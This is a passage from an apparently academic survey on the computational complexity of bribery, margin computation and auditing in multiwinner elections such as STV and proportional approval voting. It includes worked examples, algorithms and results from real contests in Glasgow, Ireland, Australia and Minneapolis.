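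Zhou and Guo also showed that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters. With n voters, at most n candidates have any first choices, and the rest drop out in the first round. The problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. Their algorithm tries every order of elimination and, for each, solves an integer program whose variables count how many voters change from one ranking to another. With four candidates, there are at most 384 orders and 576 variables. With ten, the bounds are about 3.7 billion orders and 13 trillion variables, so the guarantee has no practical use.

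### Ties

STV also needs a rule for ties, since the choice of who drops out can change the result. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules*, by Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2017), counts a committee as a winner if some way of breaking the ties elects it. Finding one such committee is easy, because the count can break each tie arbitrarily. *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, in which Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia studied how STV should break ties, showed that deciding whether a particular committee can win is NP-hard. Each two-way tie can split the count into two, so 20 such ties could produce more than a million counts.

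Under this convention, the bribery problem is hard even with a budget of zero, as it is under proportional approval voting (PAV). Unlike under PAV, a briber can easily prove that p is on some winning committee by listing how to break each tie, so the problem remains in NP. A fixed order for breaking ties removes this source of difficulty, but Xia's hardness result holds for every such order.

### From one seat to several

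Apart from the result on ties, all these theorems are for one seat. Bredereck and colleagues left STV out of their main study of shift bribery in committee elections to keep the number of rules small. Blom, Ek and colleagues point out in *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) that the margin must be at least as hard to compute for STV in general as for one-seat elections, which are a special case.

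Xia's result also extends to any fixed number of seats, k. We can add k − 1 safe candidates, each with twice as many supporters as the one-seat election has ballots, and have those supporters rank nobody else. The safe candidates win the first k − 1 seats, and their surplus votes transfer to nobody. The quota is larger than the number of ballots in the original election, so the last seat goes to the original candidate who is left after the others are eliminated. A briber who changes a safe candidate's ballot can add a vote for c but can't take one from d, so c can at best tie with d. If ties go to d, the margin is one ballot exactly when it was one ballot in the original election.

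The shift bribery proofs extend the same way if bribing the safe candidates' supporters costs more than the briber's budget. Bribery for a coalition of candidates is therefore also NP-hard under STV. But only one seat is in doubt in all these elections, so the proofs don't show how much harder surplus transfers make the problem.

### What surplus transfers add

In a one-seat election, each ballot counts in full for the remaining candidate its voter ranks highest. A candidate's total in any round therefore depends only on who is still in the count, not on the order in which the others dropped out. With ten candidates, there are only 1,023 possible groups of remaining candidates, and each group has one set of totals.

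With several seats, the totals also depend on when each winner reached the quota. In the election with five candidates, suppose 50 of E's supporters rank A first instead, so that E starts with 300 votes, eight short of the quota. When C wins the first seat, the 110 ballots that rank C, E, D now go to E instead of skipping to D. They raise E to about 344 votes, which wins E a seat, and then move on to D with only about a tenth of the value they had when they reached E.

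D now has 163 votes instead of 202, although no ballot that ranks D has changed. The same two candidates win the first two seats in both cases. A briber who wants to help D must therefore consider whether E reaches the quota before or after C's surplus is transferred.

Transfer values also make each course of the count harder to analyse. Suppose C is elected with V ballots, y of which go next to D. If the quota is Q, they add y × (V − Q)/V votes to D's total. A bribe can change both y and V, so D's total is no longer the simple sum over ballots that it is in a one-seat election. A ballot that has helped elect two candidates is worth the product of two such fractions. The integer programs for one seat, and those for PAV, rely on conditions that are linear in the numbers of ballots, so for several seats Blom and colleagues have to use non-linear programs.

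The result can also depend on how a jurisdiction divides the surplus. Scotland and the United States use the method described here, which reduces each ballot in proportion to its current value. Most Australian STV elections instead divide the surplus equally among all the ballots in the winner's pile. In the altered election, E's pile has 300 ballots worth a full vote and 110 worth 0.396. Under the Australian method, the 110 ballots get the same value as the others and bring D to 168 votes instead of 163. In a close race, the same ballots could therefore produce different margins in Scotland and Australia.

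## The single transferable vote in real elections: computing the margin

Computing the margin of an STV election is NP-hard, but officials sometimes need to know it for a particular election. Western Australia elected six senators in 2013, and during a recount officials found that 1,375 ballots they had already checked were missing. The state had to vote again in 2014. Blom and colleagues point out that a margin above 1,375 would have shown that the missing ballots could not have changed the result.

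Nobody could compute that margin, and the gap between the last two candidates is a poor substitute. In Tasmania in 2016, a difference of 141 votes decided the last seat in a count of more than 300,000 ballots, so errors on 71 ballots might have changed the result, according to *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016). The true margin could have been even smaller, because changing an earlier round may take fewer ballots, as it did in San Francisco's District 7.

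### Working from both sides

Any set of changed ballots that alters the winners gives an upper bound on the margin. A lower bound is harder to find, because it requires proof that no smaller set would work. If the two bounds are equal, the margin is known exactly. A briber can use an upper bound, since it comes with a bribe that works, but an auditor needs a lower bound, which guarantees that fewer errors than that can't have changed the result.

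The five-candidate election from the previous section shows how both bounds work. The quota is 308. After C and E win the first two seats, A has 250 votes, D has 202 and B has 120. B is then eliminated, and A wins the third seat.

One way to find an upper bound on the margin is to take each round in which a loser drops out and make a later winner drop out instead. Moving 66 ballots from A to B, as in the previous section, does this, and 65 are enough if A loses the resulting tie. Another way is to give a loser enough first choices to reach the quota, which takes 188 changed ballots for B. The newer algorithms also use ConcreteSTV, a program that tries specific changes, including taking votes from candidates who won seats, and recounts the ballots to see whether the winners change. The best upper bound in this election is 65.

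### Searching the possible counts

For the lower bound, the algorithm of Blom and colleagues searches through the ways the count could go. It works with the beginnings of counts, such as "C wins a seat, then E wins a seat", and uses a method called branch and bound:

1. List every possible first step, in which one candidate either wins a seat or drops out.
2. For each beginning, compute a lower bound on the number of changed ballots that any count starting this way would need.
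3. Discard every beginning whose lower bound is no smaller than the best upper bound so far. This also removes all its continuations.
4. Take the beginning with the smallest lower bound, extend it by every possible next step, and return to step 2. Ignore counts that elect the original winners.

If the algorithm reaches a complete count that needs fewer changes than the current limit, that count's number of changes becomes the new limit. The search ends when there are no partial counts left to extend.

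Algorithms for one-seat elections build the count backwards from the last round. With several seats, the search has to start from the first round, because the order of earlier rounds affects the totals in later rounds.

The election with five candidates has ten possible first steps. No candidate can be eliminated while C has a quota, and C would have to lose 203 votes to fall below it. Anyone else would have to overtake C to win the first seat, which takes at least 80 changed ballots even for E. All of these exceed 65, so the only first step left is C winning a seat. Eight second steps can follow it. Seven of them need between 65 and 188 changed ballots, which leaves only E winning a seat.

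### Three quick lower bounds

The algorithm computes the lower bounds from the highest and lowest totals each candidate could have at that point.

The elimination bound uses the fact that a candidate drops out only if nobody has fewer votes. Suppose A must drop out in the third round, but A has 250 votes and B has at most 120. Each changed ballot can narrow this gap by at most two votes, so at least 65 ballots must change.

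The quota bound applies to a candidate who wins a seat while there are still more candidates than seats, because that candidate needs a quota. To win a seat in the third round, D must go from at most 202 votes to 308. Each changed ballot adds at most one vote, so at least 106 ballots must change.

The displacement bound accounts for changes needed later in the count. Once C and E have won their seats, nothing has changed yet, and the other two bounds are zero. But for the result to change, B or D must take A's place. D is closer, with at most 202 votes to A's 250, so at least 24 ballots must change. The algorithm also checks what the replacement needs to reach a quota, or to outlast enough rivals to win a seat without one, but here that doesn't raise the bound.

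In fact 24 ballots are not enough, because B's votes go to A when B drops out. The algorithm discovers this when it examines the six possible third steps:

| Third step | Changed ballots needed, at least | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drops out | 65 | A has 250 votes, B at most 120 |
| B drops out | 84 | A then has 370, D at most 202 |
| D drops out | 65 | B must still overtake A |
| B wins a seat | 188 | B has at most 120, the quota is 308 |
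| D wins a seat | 106 | D has at most 202, the quota is 308 |
| A wins a seat | none | The original winners |

None of these steps can change the result with fewer than 65 ballots, so the margin is exactly 65, or 66 if the briber must avoid the tie. The search examined only 24 beginnings.

### The fewest changes for a given order

These bounds check one candidate or one pair of candidates at a time. A bribe has to meet the conditions of every round at once, and the algorithm can compute a stronger bound by solving an optimisation problem for a given beginning. For each possible ranking s, let N(s) be the number of ballots originally cast with that ranking. The unknowns are p(s), the number of ballots changed to s, and m(s), the number changed from s to something else. The program minimises the sum of all p(s), subject to these conditions:

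- The new number of ballots with ranking s is N(s) + p(s) − m(s), and the total number of ballots stays the same.
- Each candidate who drops out has the lowest total in that round, and less than a quota.
- Each candidate who wins a seat has a quota, unless only as many candidates remain as there are seats.
- A winner with V votes passes on ballots at a transfer value t, where t × V = V − Q and Q is the quota.

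The last condition multiplies two unknowns, which makes the program non-linear. The program also has yes-or-no variables that record when each candidate reaches a quota, because ballots then skip that candidate.

Adding rounds to a partial count adds conditions, which can raise the minimum but never lower it. The minimum for a partial count is therefore a lower bound for every count that begins with the same rounds.

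Long orders make the program too large to solve. With ten candidates, a voter who may leave some candidates unranked has almost ten million possible rankings. The program groups rankings whose ballots would move between the same candidates in every round. It also merges candidates who drop out one after another into a single candidate who drops out in one round. For example, if C wins a seat, then B, E and F drop out, and then D wins a seat, the program merges B and E but keeps F separate, because merging all three makes the bounds too weak.

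Merging removes the requirement that B and E each had the lowest total when they were eliminated. This can lower the computed minimum, so it is still a valid lower bound but may no longer be the exact number of changes. The elimination bound still applies to B and E individually.

### What the newer versions improved

The original algorithm replaced the products in the larger programs with linear approximations, which weakened the bounds. It also used the most cautious value for any ballot that might have passed through a winner's surplus, counting it as a full vote in a candidate's highest possible total and as zero in the lowest. In the example, D's highest total would have been 510 instead of 202, and the quota bound for D would have been zero instead of 106.

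In 2025, Blom and colleagues introduced tighter limits on the value of each ballot, the displacement bound, and better upper bounds, and they solved the non-linear program directly. Their algorithm also avoids repeated work. If two beginnings look the same after merging because they differ only in the order in which the same candidates dropped out, it keeps only the one whose bound is lower.

The changes were tested on 230 real contests, with eight processors and three hours for each run. The displacement bound helped most. The rule against repeated work also saved time in most contests, but in the hardest ones it often just lengthened the run. Contests with five seats were still difficult. In Meath, an Irish constituency with 15 candidates, the best lower bound on the margin was 854 ballots and the upper bound was 1,113.

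The 2026 version keeps the same design and improves the results for several contests. For the Northern Territory's 2022 Senate election, the lower bound rose from 656 ballots to 5,092. Some of the improvement may come from using a computer with 32 processors instead of eight.

### How close real elections were

Blom and colleagues ran the 2026 version on 37 contests, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per contest. They ran the original algorithm on the same machine, so the difference between the two lower bounds in the table comes from the improved method.

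| Contest | Seats | Candidates | Lower bound, original algorithm | Lower bound, 2026 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollokshields, Glasgow, 2007 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Calton, Glasgow, 2007 | 3 | 10 | 364 | 364 | 376 |
| Shettleston, Glasgow, 2007 | 4 | 11 | 270 | 353 | 353 |
| Springburn, Glasgow, 2007 | 3 | 10 | 505 | 528 | 528 |
| Northern Territory Senate, 2013 | 2 | 24 | 212 | 2,298 | 2,298 |
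| Northern Territory Senate, 2022 | 2 | 17 | 474 | 5,092 | 11,412 |
| Australian Capital Territory Senate, 2022 | 2 | 23 | 85 | 319 | 11,078 |
| Australian Capital Territory Senate, 2025 | 2 | 14 | 12,358 | 16,722 | 23,121 |

The exact margin is known for 12 of Glasgow's 21 wards, and in the other nine the upper and lower bounds differ by at most 12 ballots. Changing three ballots would have altered the result in Pollokshields, where the quota was 2,392. In Springburn, where the quota was only 1,353, it would have taken 528 changed ballots, almost a tenth of the total. The exact margin is also known for two Irish constituencies from 2002, at 211 ballots in Dublin North and 366 in Dublin West, and for four two-seat contests in Minneapolis, where each computation took less than a second.

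The number of candidates seems to affect the difficulty of computing the margin more than the number of seats does. The Minneapolis contests had between four and seven candidates. The ten Australian Senate contests also filled two seats, but with 14 to 27 candidates, and only one has an exact margin. For the other nine, the computation reached the time limit with wide gaps between the bounds. Most Australian senators, like those from Western Australia, are elected in contests for six or 12 seats, sometimes with more than 150 candidates, and the margins in these contests cannot yet be computed.

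The Senate divides surpluses differently from the method used in these calculations, but with two seats this makes no difference because only one surplus transfer takes place.

### Auditing an STV election

A lower bound can be useful even when it is far from the exact margin. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the computer's records of them. They stop when the evidence for the reported winners is strong enough, and otherwise count every ballot by hand. If the reported result is wrong, the chance that the audit fails to correct it is below a preset limit, such as 5%.

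Efficient audits exist for many voting rules, but they usually measure how much each error helped or hurt a particular candidate, which is hard to do under STV. In *Doing More With Less*, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025) instead check only whether each record matches its ballot. If the winners are wrong, the number of mismatches must be at least the margin. The audit therefore only has to show that there are fewer mismatches than the lower bound on the margin.

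Suppose the lower bound on the margin is 6% of the ballots. If 6% of the records were wrong, 50 randomly chosen ballots would all match their records less than 5% of the time. An audit that finds no mismatch in 50 ballots can therefore stop, however many people voted.

Ek and colleagues simulated audits of five Scottish council wards with three or four seats. They believe these are the first efficient audits of STV contests with more than two seats. The average sample ranged across the wards from 47 to 168 ballots if every record was right, and from 58 to 349 if 0.3% were wrong. The largest sample was in Glasgow's Greater Pollok ward, where the lower bound on the margin was 161 of 8,869 ballots. The 2025 algorithm raised that bound to 436, which would reduce the sample to about 60.

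Blom and colleagues give similar figures for the Northern Territory's 2022 Senate election, in which voters cast about 104,000 ballots.

| Share of records that are wrong | Sample with the original lower bound | Sample with the 2026 lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | more than 1,000 | about 55 |
| 1% | almost 100,000 | 106 |

These sample sizes match the simulations for margins of 0.6% and 6%, but the two lower bounds are 0.46% and 4.9% of the ballots, so the real samples would be somewhat larger. The contrast between them would remain. Knowing the exact margin would reduce the sample only a little further, because even at 10%, close to the upper bound, the audit would need about 30 ballots.

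In the Australian Capital Territory in the same year, by contrast, the lower bound on the margin is only about 0.1% of the ballots. An audit would need to check more than 3,000 ballots even if every record were right, and would end in nearly a full count if one record in 1,000 were wrong. However, the smallest known change that would alter the result involves 11,078 ballots.

The method is pessimistic because it treats every mismatch as a threat to the result, even errors that had taken votes away from the winners. It also requires a computer record that officials can match to each paper ballot, and not every voting system provides one.

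### What a campaign wants to know

An auditor asks whether any winner could change, but a briber or a campaign usually has a particular candidate in mind. In the election with five candidates, the smallest change without a tie alters 66 ballots and elects D. A briber working for B needs to pay more voters, but 72 are enough if 61 of A's supporters and 11 of C's supporters switch to B. C then has a smaller surplus to pass on, and the third round begins with A on 189, D on 191 and B on 192. A and D drop out in turn, and B wins the seat. To find the fewest ballots that must change to elect a chosen candidate, the search would have to ignore every count in which that candidate loses, not only those that elect the original winners.

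A campaign may also add ballots by bringing out new voters. If 131 new voters rank only B, B has 251 votes against A's 250. The new ballots also raise the quota to 341, which shrinks C's surplus, so D has only 169 votes and drops out first. B then beats A. Adding fewer than 131 ballots cannot change the result. Changing the fewest existing ballots needed to alter the result would elect D instead of B.

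Including Western Australia's missing ballots would have added ballots to the count, which changes the quota. A margin that counts changed ballots therefore doesn't strictly settle whether the missing ones mattered. Blom and colleagues leave added and removed ballots to future work.

Deshpande and colleagues solve the problem of adding ballots for a chosen candidate. They first fix who wins or drops out in each round, and then find the fewest new ballots that produce exactly that count:

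1. Choose a number of new ballots, which determines the quota.
2. Go through the rounds in order, and work out how many votes each candidate lacks to win a seat or stay in the count as planned.
3. Supply these votes. If an earlier new ballot has been released because its candidate won or dropped out, add the next name to that ballot instead of using a new one.
4. Repeat with other numbers of new ballots, narrowing the range by half each time, until the smallest number that works is found.

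This is the polynomial-time method mentioned in the previous section. The formula there gives almost two trillion possible counts for 13 candidates and one seat.

Deshpande and colleagues reduce this number in two ways without changing the answer. First, at most k candidates can win by reaching a quota, which rules out most patterns of wins and eliminations. With 13 candidates and one seat, 13 patterns remain out of 4,096 for each final order. Second, they remove groups of weak candidates who cannot affect the result. If the campaign can add at most B ballots, a group can be removed when each member would still trail every candidate outside the group after receiving the votes of the rest of the group and all B new ballots. Everyone in the group then drops out first, and the order in which they do so doesn't affect the later rounds.

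How much this helps depends on the election. If all the candidates are within B votes of each other, nobody can be removed.

### A poll with 13 candidates

In a national poll from September 2023, 801 people ranked the 13 candidates for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination. With up to 5% of new votes allowed, the method could remove eight candidates. Finding the best plans then took 21 seconds on a laptop, instead of an estimated 1,186 days.

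Trump won the simulated count and Haley came second. Trump's rivals could each overtake him with the fewest extra votes by adding first-choice votes for themselves. DeSantis needed 12.87% more votes, Ramaswamy 17.75% and Haley 24.8%. Haley needed the most, even though she had beaten the other two, because many of her supporters preferred DeSantis and Ramaswamy to Trump, but DeSantis and Ramaswamy supporters were less likely to prefer her to Trump.

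Ramaswamy and DeSantis could each have reached second place with fewer added votes by helping Christie. Many of Christie's supporters ranked Haley next, so she gained votes when he dropped out. An extra 1.25% of votes for Christie would have let him outlast Haley and put Ramaswamy second, whereas Ramaswamy would have needed an extra 4.25% for himself. DeSantis would have needed 2% for Christie and 0.87% for himself, instead of 6.63% for himself alone.

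In a smaller example with 100 voters, two seats and four candidates, B can win a seat if two new voters support D. C is then eliminated before D, and most of C's votes go to B. Without the added votes for D, B would need at least six new first-choice votes to win.

The proof that helping losers is usually the most efficient plan relies on the fact that a loser's ballots transfer at full value, while a winner's transfer at only a fraction of their value. Except in an unusual case, the best new ballots therefore name only candidates who will lose, followed by at most one who will win.

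### When the poll is wrong

All these plans assume that the poll is exactly right. To see what happens if it isn't, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the 801 respondents, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and ran the same plans on each sample. They also computed how often each candidate could have reached the top two with up to 5% of new votes if the campaign had known that sample's ballots exactly.

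| Candidate | Top two without a plan | Top two with the plan from the original poll | Top two if the campaign knew the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy | 24% | 39% | 92% |
| DeSantis | 5% | 20% | 74% |
| Christie | 2% | 27% | 48% |

The plans improve each candidate's chances but usually fail, and they also help rivals. DeSantis's plan raises Ramaswamy's chance of reaching the top two from 24% to 38%, which is almost twice DeSantis's own chance. The best plan changes from sample to sample. When Ramaswamy needed help, adding votes only for Christie was best in 39% of the samples, and adding votes only for Ramaswamy was best in 28%.

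The real risk is probably greater, because resampling measures only the error from interviewing 801 people. Research has found that the actual error of ordinary election polls is about twice the stated margin, since samples can be biased and opinions change.

The comparison also shows how much a briber's success depends on knowing every ballot. Ramaswamy's campaign would have succeeded in more than nine samples out of ten with that knowledge, but in fewer than four out of ten with only the original poll. Adding only first-choice votes for Ramaswamy would have been safer, but would have cost more than three times as much.

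## What makes a cheap bribe easy or hard to find

In the election with 100 voters, a briber who wants p to win a seat outright must pay some of party A's 80 voters, and how many depends on the voting rule. A briber may also want all three seats on the committee. Suppose p's party nominates q and r too, and its 20 supporters back all three, dividing their votes evenly where that helps. The last column shows how many voters the briber must then pay for all three candidates to win.

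| Rule | One seat | All three seats |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV | 4 | 32 |
| STV | 5 | 56 |
| Cumulative voting, three points | 6 | 31 |
| PAV | 6 | 56 |
| Limited voting, two votes | 17 | 31 |
| Block voting | 31 | 31 |

### One seat against the whole committee

Under block voting, x bribes give each member of the new slate 20 + x votes and leave each of party A's candidates with 80 − x. The slate wins all three seats once x exceeds 30. Until then, none of its members overtakes any of party A's candidates, so winning one seat takes as many bribes as winning all three.

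For PAV we can use a simple fact about its scores. If a voter approves j members of a committee, removing any one of them costs the committee 1/j of a point from that voter, so the j possible removals cost one point in total. The committee of p, q and r has at most 20 + x supporters, so at least one of its members can leave at a cost of no more than (20 + x)/3 points. Putting a₁ in the empty seat gains 80 − x points from the voters who still back party A. For the slate to keep all three seats, the briber needs

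(20 + x)/3 > 80 − x,

which means x > 55. The 56th bribe is enough, because 76 votes divided by three is 25⅓ and party A has 24 votes left. The second seat takes 31 bribes, so the seats cost 6, 31 and 56. Each seat after the first costs another quarter of the electorate.

Under STV the slate also needs 56 bribes. The briber divides the first choices of its 76 voters into 26 for p, 25 for q and 25 for r. Party A's 24 remaining votes end up with one candidate, who is eliminated. If all 76 voters instead ranked p, q and r in that order, p and q would each keep a quota of 26 and r would inherit only 24 votes, tying with party A's candidate. The briber would then have to bribe a 57th voter. With 55 bribes, the briber could at best get a four-way tie at 25 votes each.

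Under proportional rules, a minority of just over a quarter of the voters can hold one of three seats, whoever belongs to it. At first p's supporters are the minority, so the briber needs only 6 bribes to win one seat. After 31 bribes party A's voters are the minority, and the briber has to buy 25 more of them to take away their last seat, which brings the total for the whole committee to 56.

Under SNTV and cumulative voting, a briber can win one seat cheaply, and winning the whole committee is not expensive either. After 32 bribes under SNTV, party A's remaining 48 voters still spread their votes over three candidates, who get 16 each and lose to a slate with 18, 17 and 17. If those voters had voted only for a₁ and a₂, both would have won with 24 each. STV concentrates a party's votes automatically through transfers, and PAV has a similar effect because it gives more weight to voters without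 a winner. Under SNTV and cumulative voting, voters must concentrate their votes themselves, but the bribery problem assumes that nobody reacts to the bribes.

### A price that always works

A briber who doesn't know how party A will vote can still work out a safe price. *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* (Janson, 2018) studies how large a group of voters must be to be sure of a given number of seats, however everyone else votes. A smaller group may also win if its opponents divide their votes badly, so the threshold is an upper limit on the price of a seat.

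For limited voting, suppose W of the n voters support p and each voter has v votes. To keep p out, k rivals must each get at least W votes, but the other voters have only v(n − W) votes between them. So p is sure of a seat if

W > v(n − W)/k, that is, if W/n > v/(v + k).

With v = 1 this share is 1/(k + 1), and under block voting it is one half. Under cumulative voting it is also 1/(k + 1), because p's supporters can put all their points on p. Janson traces the argument to Droop, who argued that under cumulative voting, if one candidate has more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes, k others can't each have at least as many.

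| Rule | Share sure of one seat | Bribes | Share sure of all three seats | Bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV, cumulative voting, STV, PAV | more than 1/4 | 6 | more than 3/4 | 56 |
| Limited voting, two votes | more than 2/5 | 21 | more than 3/5 | 41 |
| Block voting | more than 1/2 | 31 | more than 1/2 | 31 |

The two shares in each row add up to one, because taking every seat means reducing the opponents to a share too small to secure a seat. A rule that makes the first seat harder to buy therefore makes the last one easier. Winning two of the three seats takes 31 bribes under all six rules, because more than half of the voters can always secure a majority of the seats when the number of seats is odd.

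No rule for electing k winners can guarantee a seat to every group with much less than 1/(k + 1) of the voters. If k + 1 equal groups each back a different candidate, at least one of those candidates must lose.

Under STV the threshold follows from Woodall's Droop Proportionality Criterion. If more than ℓ · n/(k + 1) voters rank the same set of at least ℓ candidates above everyone else, in any order, at least ℓ of those candidates win. Janson notes that rounding the quota to a whole number can cause small violations, such as the tie at 24 votes. In that example the 76 voters were more than three quarters of the electorate, but they weren't sure of the third seat if they all ranked the slate in the same order.

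PAV guarantees extended justified representation, which means that if a large enough group of voters has ℓ approved candidates in common, at least one voter in the group approves ℓ or more members of the committee. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) proved this for groups of at least ℓ · n/k voters, where n/k is the Hare quota. For one seat in our election, that means 34 supporters, or 14 bribes. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, credit Janson with proving that PAV also meets the stricter version based on the Droop quota, which covers every group of more than ℓ · n/(k + 1) voters. Under that version, 26 supporters are enough for one seat.

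To prove this for one seat, suppose W voters approve only p, and p isn't on the committee. If we add up the points lost by removing each of the k committee members separately, each of the other n − W voters contributes at most one point to the total. Removing some member therefore lowers the score by at most (n − W)/k, and adding p raises it by W. If W is larger than (n − W)/k, the swap raises the score, so the committee can't have been the winner.

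This protects p only if p's supporters approve no other winner. That is why 20 added approvals aren't enough in the election with 100 voters, even though they give p 40 supporters.

The core, a more demanding condition, also covers groups whose members approve different candidates. It requires that no group entitled to t seats can name t candidates such that every member approves more of them than of the winning committee. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (2025) gives an election with six seats in which PAV fails this condition under the Droop quota. This failure doesn't matter to a briber, because bought voters can all cast the same ballot.

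The same reasoning applies to one of the seat-by-seat rules, Phragmén's rule. It meets a weaker guarantee with the Droop quota, under which the group's members approve at least ℓ winners between them. If they all approve exactly the same ℓ candidates, those candidates must win, so the price limit is the same as under PAV. Sequential PAV lacks extended justified representation even with the Hare quota, according to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020).

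A briber can easily find a bribe that reaches the threshold by subtracting the number of p's firm supporters from the threshold and buying that many of the cheapest other voters. The hardness results all concern finding a cheaper bribe.

Giving a loser a full quota of first choices always changes the result of an STV election, so the margin, meaning the fewest ballots that must be changed to alter the result, is never more than the quota. In real elections it is often much smaller. In the contests that Blom and colleagues analysed, the margin was 211 ballots in Dublin North, where the quota was 8,789, and 366 in Dublin West, where the quota was 7,498. Of the 12 Glasgow wards with exact margins, six had margins below 12% of the quota, and the largest was 39%. In Minneapolis, margins ranged from 8% to 73% of the quota.

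### What one small change can do

The cheapest bribe buys a single minimal change to one ballot. On a ranked ballot, that change is a swap of two adjacent candidates. Bredereck and colleagues (2017) asked how many committee members one such swap can replace, and called the largest possible number the rule's robustness level. Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about adding, removing or moving one approval.

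| Rule | Minimal change | Members it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV, block voting, k highest Borda scores | swap | 1 |
| STV, Chamberlin–Courant | swap | all k |
| Approval voting | any change to one approval | 1 |
| PAV, sequential PAV, greedy approval voting, Phragmén | any change to one approval | all k |
| Satisfaction approval voting | moved approval | 1 |
| Satisfaction approval voting | added or removed approval | all k |

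None of the standard rules that Bredereck and colleagues studied falls between the two extremes. They can construct a rule at any level in between by filling some of the seats by Borda scores and the rest by the Chamberlin–Courant rule.

The level is 1 when the rule adds up points and a change raises at most one candidate's total and lowers at most one other's. One candidate may rise into the top k and replace the lowest-scoring member, or one member may drop out of the top k and be replaced by the next candidate. If both happen, the rising candidate takes the seat of the member who dropped out.

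For STV, Bredereck and colleagues construct an election with two blocs of k candidates, a₁ to aₖ and b₁ to bₖ. The supporters of a₁ rank the b-candidates next, and the supporters of b₁ rank the a-candidates next. Whichever of a₁ and b₁ drops out first therefore hands the seats to the other bloc. In their version, which uses almost every possible ranking, the swap produces a tie that may go either way. The idea also works with 25 voters, two seats and no ties:

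- 7 voters rank a₂ first, and 7 rank b₂ first;
- 4 rank a₁ then b₁, and 2 rank a₁ then b₂;
- 3 rank b₁ then a₁, and 2 rank b₁ then a₂.

The quota is 9. The briber pays one of the four voters who rank a₁ then b₁ to swap the two.

| | Round 1 | After b₁ drops out | Round 1 with the swap | After a₁ drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 6 | 9 | 5 | out |
| a₂ | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| b₁ | 5 | out | 6 | 9 |
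| b₂ | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The swap changes the winners from a₁ and a₂ to b₁ and b₂. This matters most to a briber who wants seats for a coalition. Under a rule with level 1, each extra seat takes at least one more small change, but under STV or PAV a single change can win the coalition all of them.

Bredereck and colleagues also prove a link between the robustness level and the difficulty of finding the winners. Suppose a rule gives every committee a score that is easy to compute, and its robustness level is 1. Then a computer can find a winning committee in polynomial time, by this method:

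1. Start from an easy election with the same number of voters, such as one where everybody ranks the same k candidates on top. Its winning committee is obvious.
2. Turn it into the real election one swap at a time.
3. After each swap, some winning committee differs from the previous one in at most one member. Score all the committees that close to the previous one and keep the best.

With 100 candidates and ten seats, each step involves 901 of some 17 trillion possible committees. With 100 voters, there are at most 495,000 steps. The method also works for any other constant level, with more committees per step.

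The argument also applies to approval ballots. Finding a winning PAV committee is NP-hard, although each committee's score is easy to compute, so PAV's level can't be constant unless P = NP. The converse of the theorem is false, because winners under STV and the seat-by-seat rules are easy to find, yet a single change can replace all of them. STV falls outside the theorem anyway, because it doesn't score committees.

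Satisfaction approval voting is unusual because it only adds up points but still has level k for added and removed approvals. Suppose there are three seats and two voters, one who approves a₁, a₂ and a₃ and one who approves b₁, b₂ and b₃. Each candidate has a third of a point. If the first voter also approves b₁, each a-candidate drops to a quarter of a point, and all three b-candidates win. Moving an approval changes only two candidates' totals, so the level for moved approvals is 1.

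### Where the difficulty comes from

Under limited and cumulative voting, a briber has trouble getting a particular candidate elected because that candidate must overtake several rivals at once. The briber has to choose which rivals to pull down and which ballots do it most efficiently. This difficulty disappears if the briber only wants to change the committee, because it changes as soon as any loser has more votes than any winner, whatever happens to the other candidates. So under limited voting the briber can use Lin's method for unseating a single winner and repeat it for every pair of a winner and a loser. With ten candidates and three seats, there are 21 pairs.

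An auditor can therefore compute the margin quickly under limited voting with three votes, although finding the cheapest bribe for a named candidate is NP-hard. Cumulative voting works the same way, with the ballots sorted by how many points each would shift between w and p. The same difference in difficulty holds for satisfaction approval voting when the briber changes single approvals. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek compute in polynomial time the fewest changes that alter the result, but finding the fewest that elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard.

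Under PAV the auditor's problem is hard because finding out who has won is already hard. This difficulty seems to come from the rule itself and not from proportionality. Casey and Elkind study a version that starts from any committee and swaps one member for one outsider as long as this raises the PAV score by at least 1/k². With 100 voters and three seats, it stops after at most 1,650 swaps. It keeps the guarantee for every group above the Droop quota, so a briber could buy a seat at the same threshold. But the briber could not rely on a fixed order of swaps, because the result can depend on the starting committee.

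Under STV and the seat-by-seat approval rules, the winners are easy to compute, but early rounds affect later ones, so the briber has to consider a huge number of ways the count could go. Under STV, surplus transfers make each of these harder to analyse.

Choosing which rivals to weaken can be computationally hard by itself. When proportional approval voting (PAV) fills only one seat, the winner is easy to find and there are no early rounds, but deciding whether a bribe within a given budget can succeed is still NP-complete if the briber buys whole ballots.

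### Does hardness protect an election?

Computational hardness can protect an election only against bribes below the threshold, because buying a quarter of the voters takes no algorithm. Below it, a briber has to find a cheaper bribe, which may be hard.

One argument that computational hardness protects elections from bribery is that many versions of the problem are hard. In *Frugal Bribery in Voting*, Dey, Misra and Narahari (2016) restrict the briber to voters who prefer the briber's candidate to the current winner, and who should therefore be easy to persuade. When these voters charge individual prices, the one-seat problem is still NP-complete under STV and Borda scoring. Under Borda, it remains NP-complete even if each voter charges one unit and the briber has only two units to spend. Dey and colleagues conclude that bribery may be infeasible in practice.

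That conclusion goes further than the proofs, which concern only the worst case. The thesis *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* makes the same argument about bribery, but it also reviews research on strategic voting and finds the barrier ineffective there in many settings.

Almost all of Walsh's test elections were easy to manipulate or to show to be safe, and Walsh also looked directly for hard ones. In many NP-hard problems, the hard instances cluster around a critical value of some parameter, where the answer switches abruptly from almost always yes to almost always no. In the voting experiments, many of these transitions were smooth, and hard instances often did not appear near them. These elections had one winner and strategic voters, so they are indirect evidence about bribery in committee elections.

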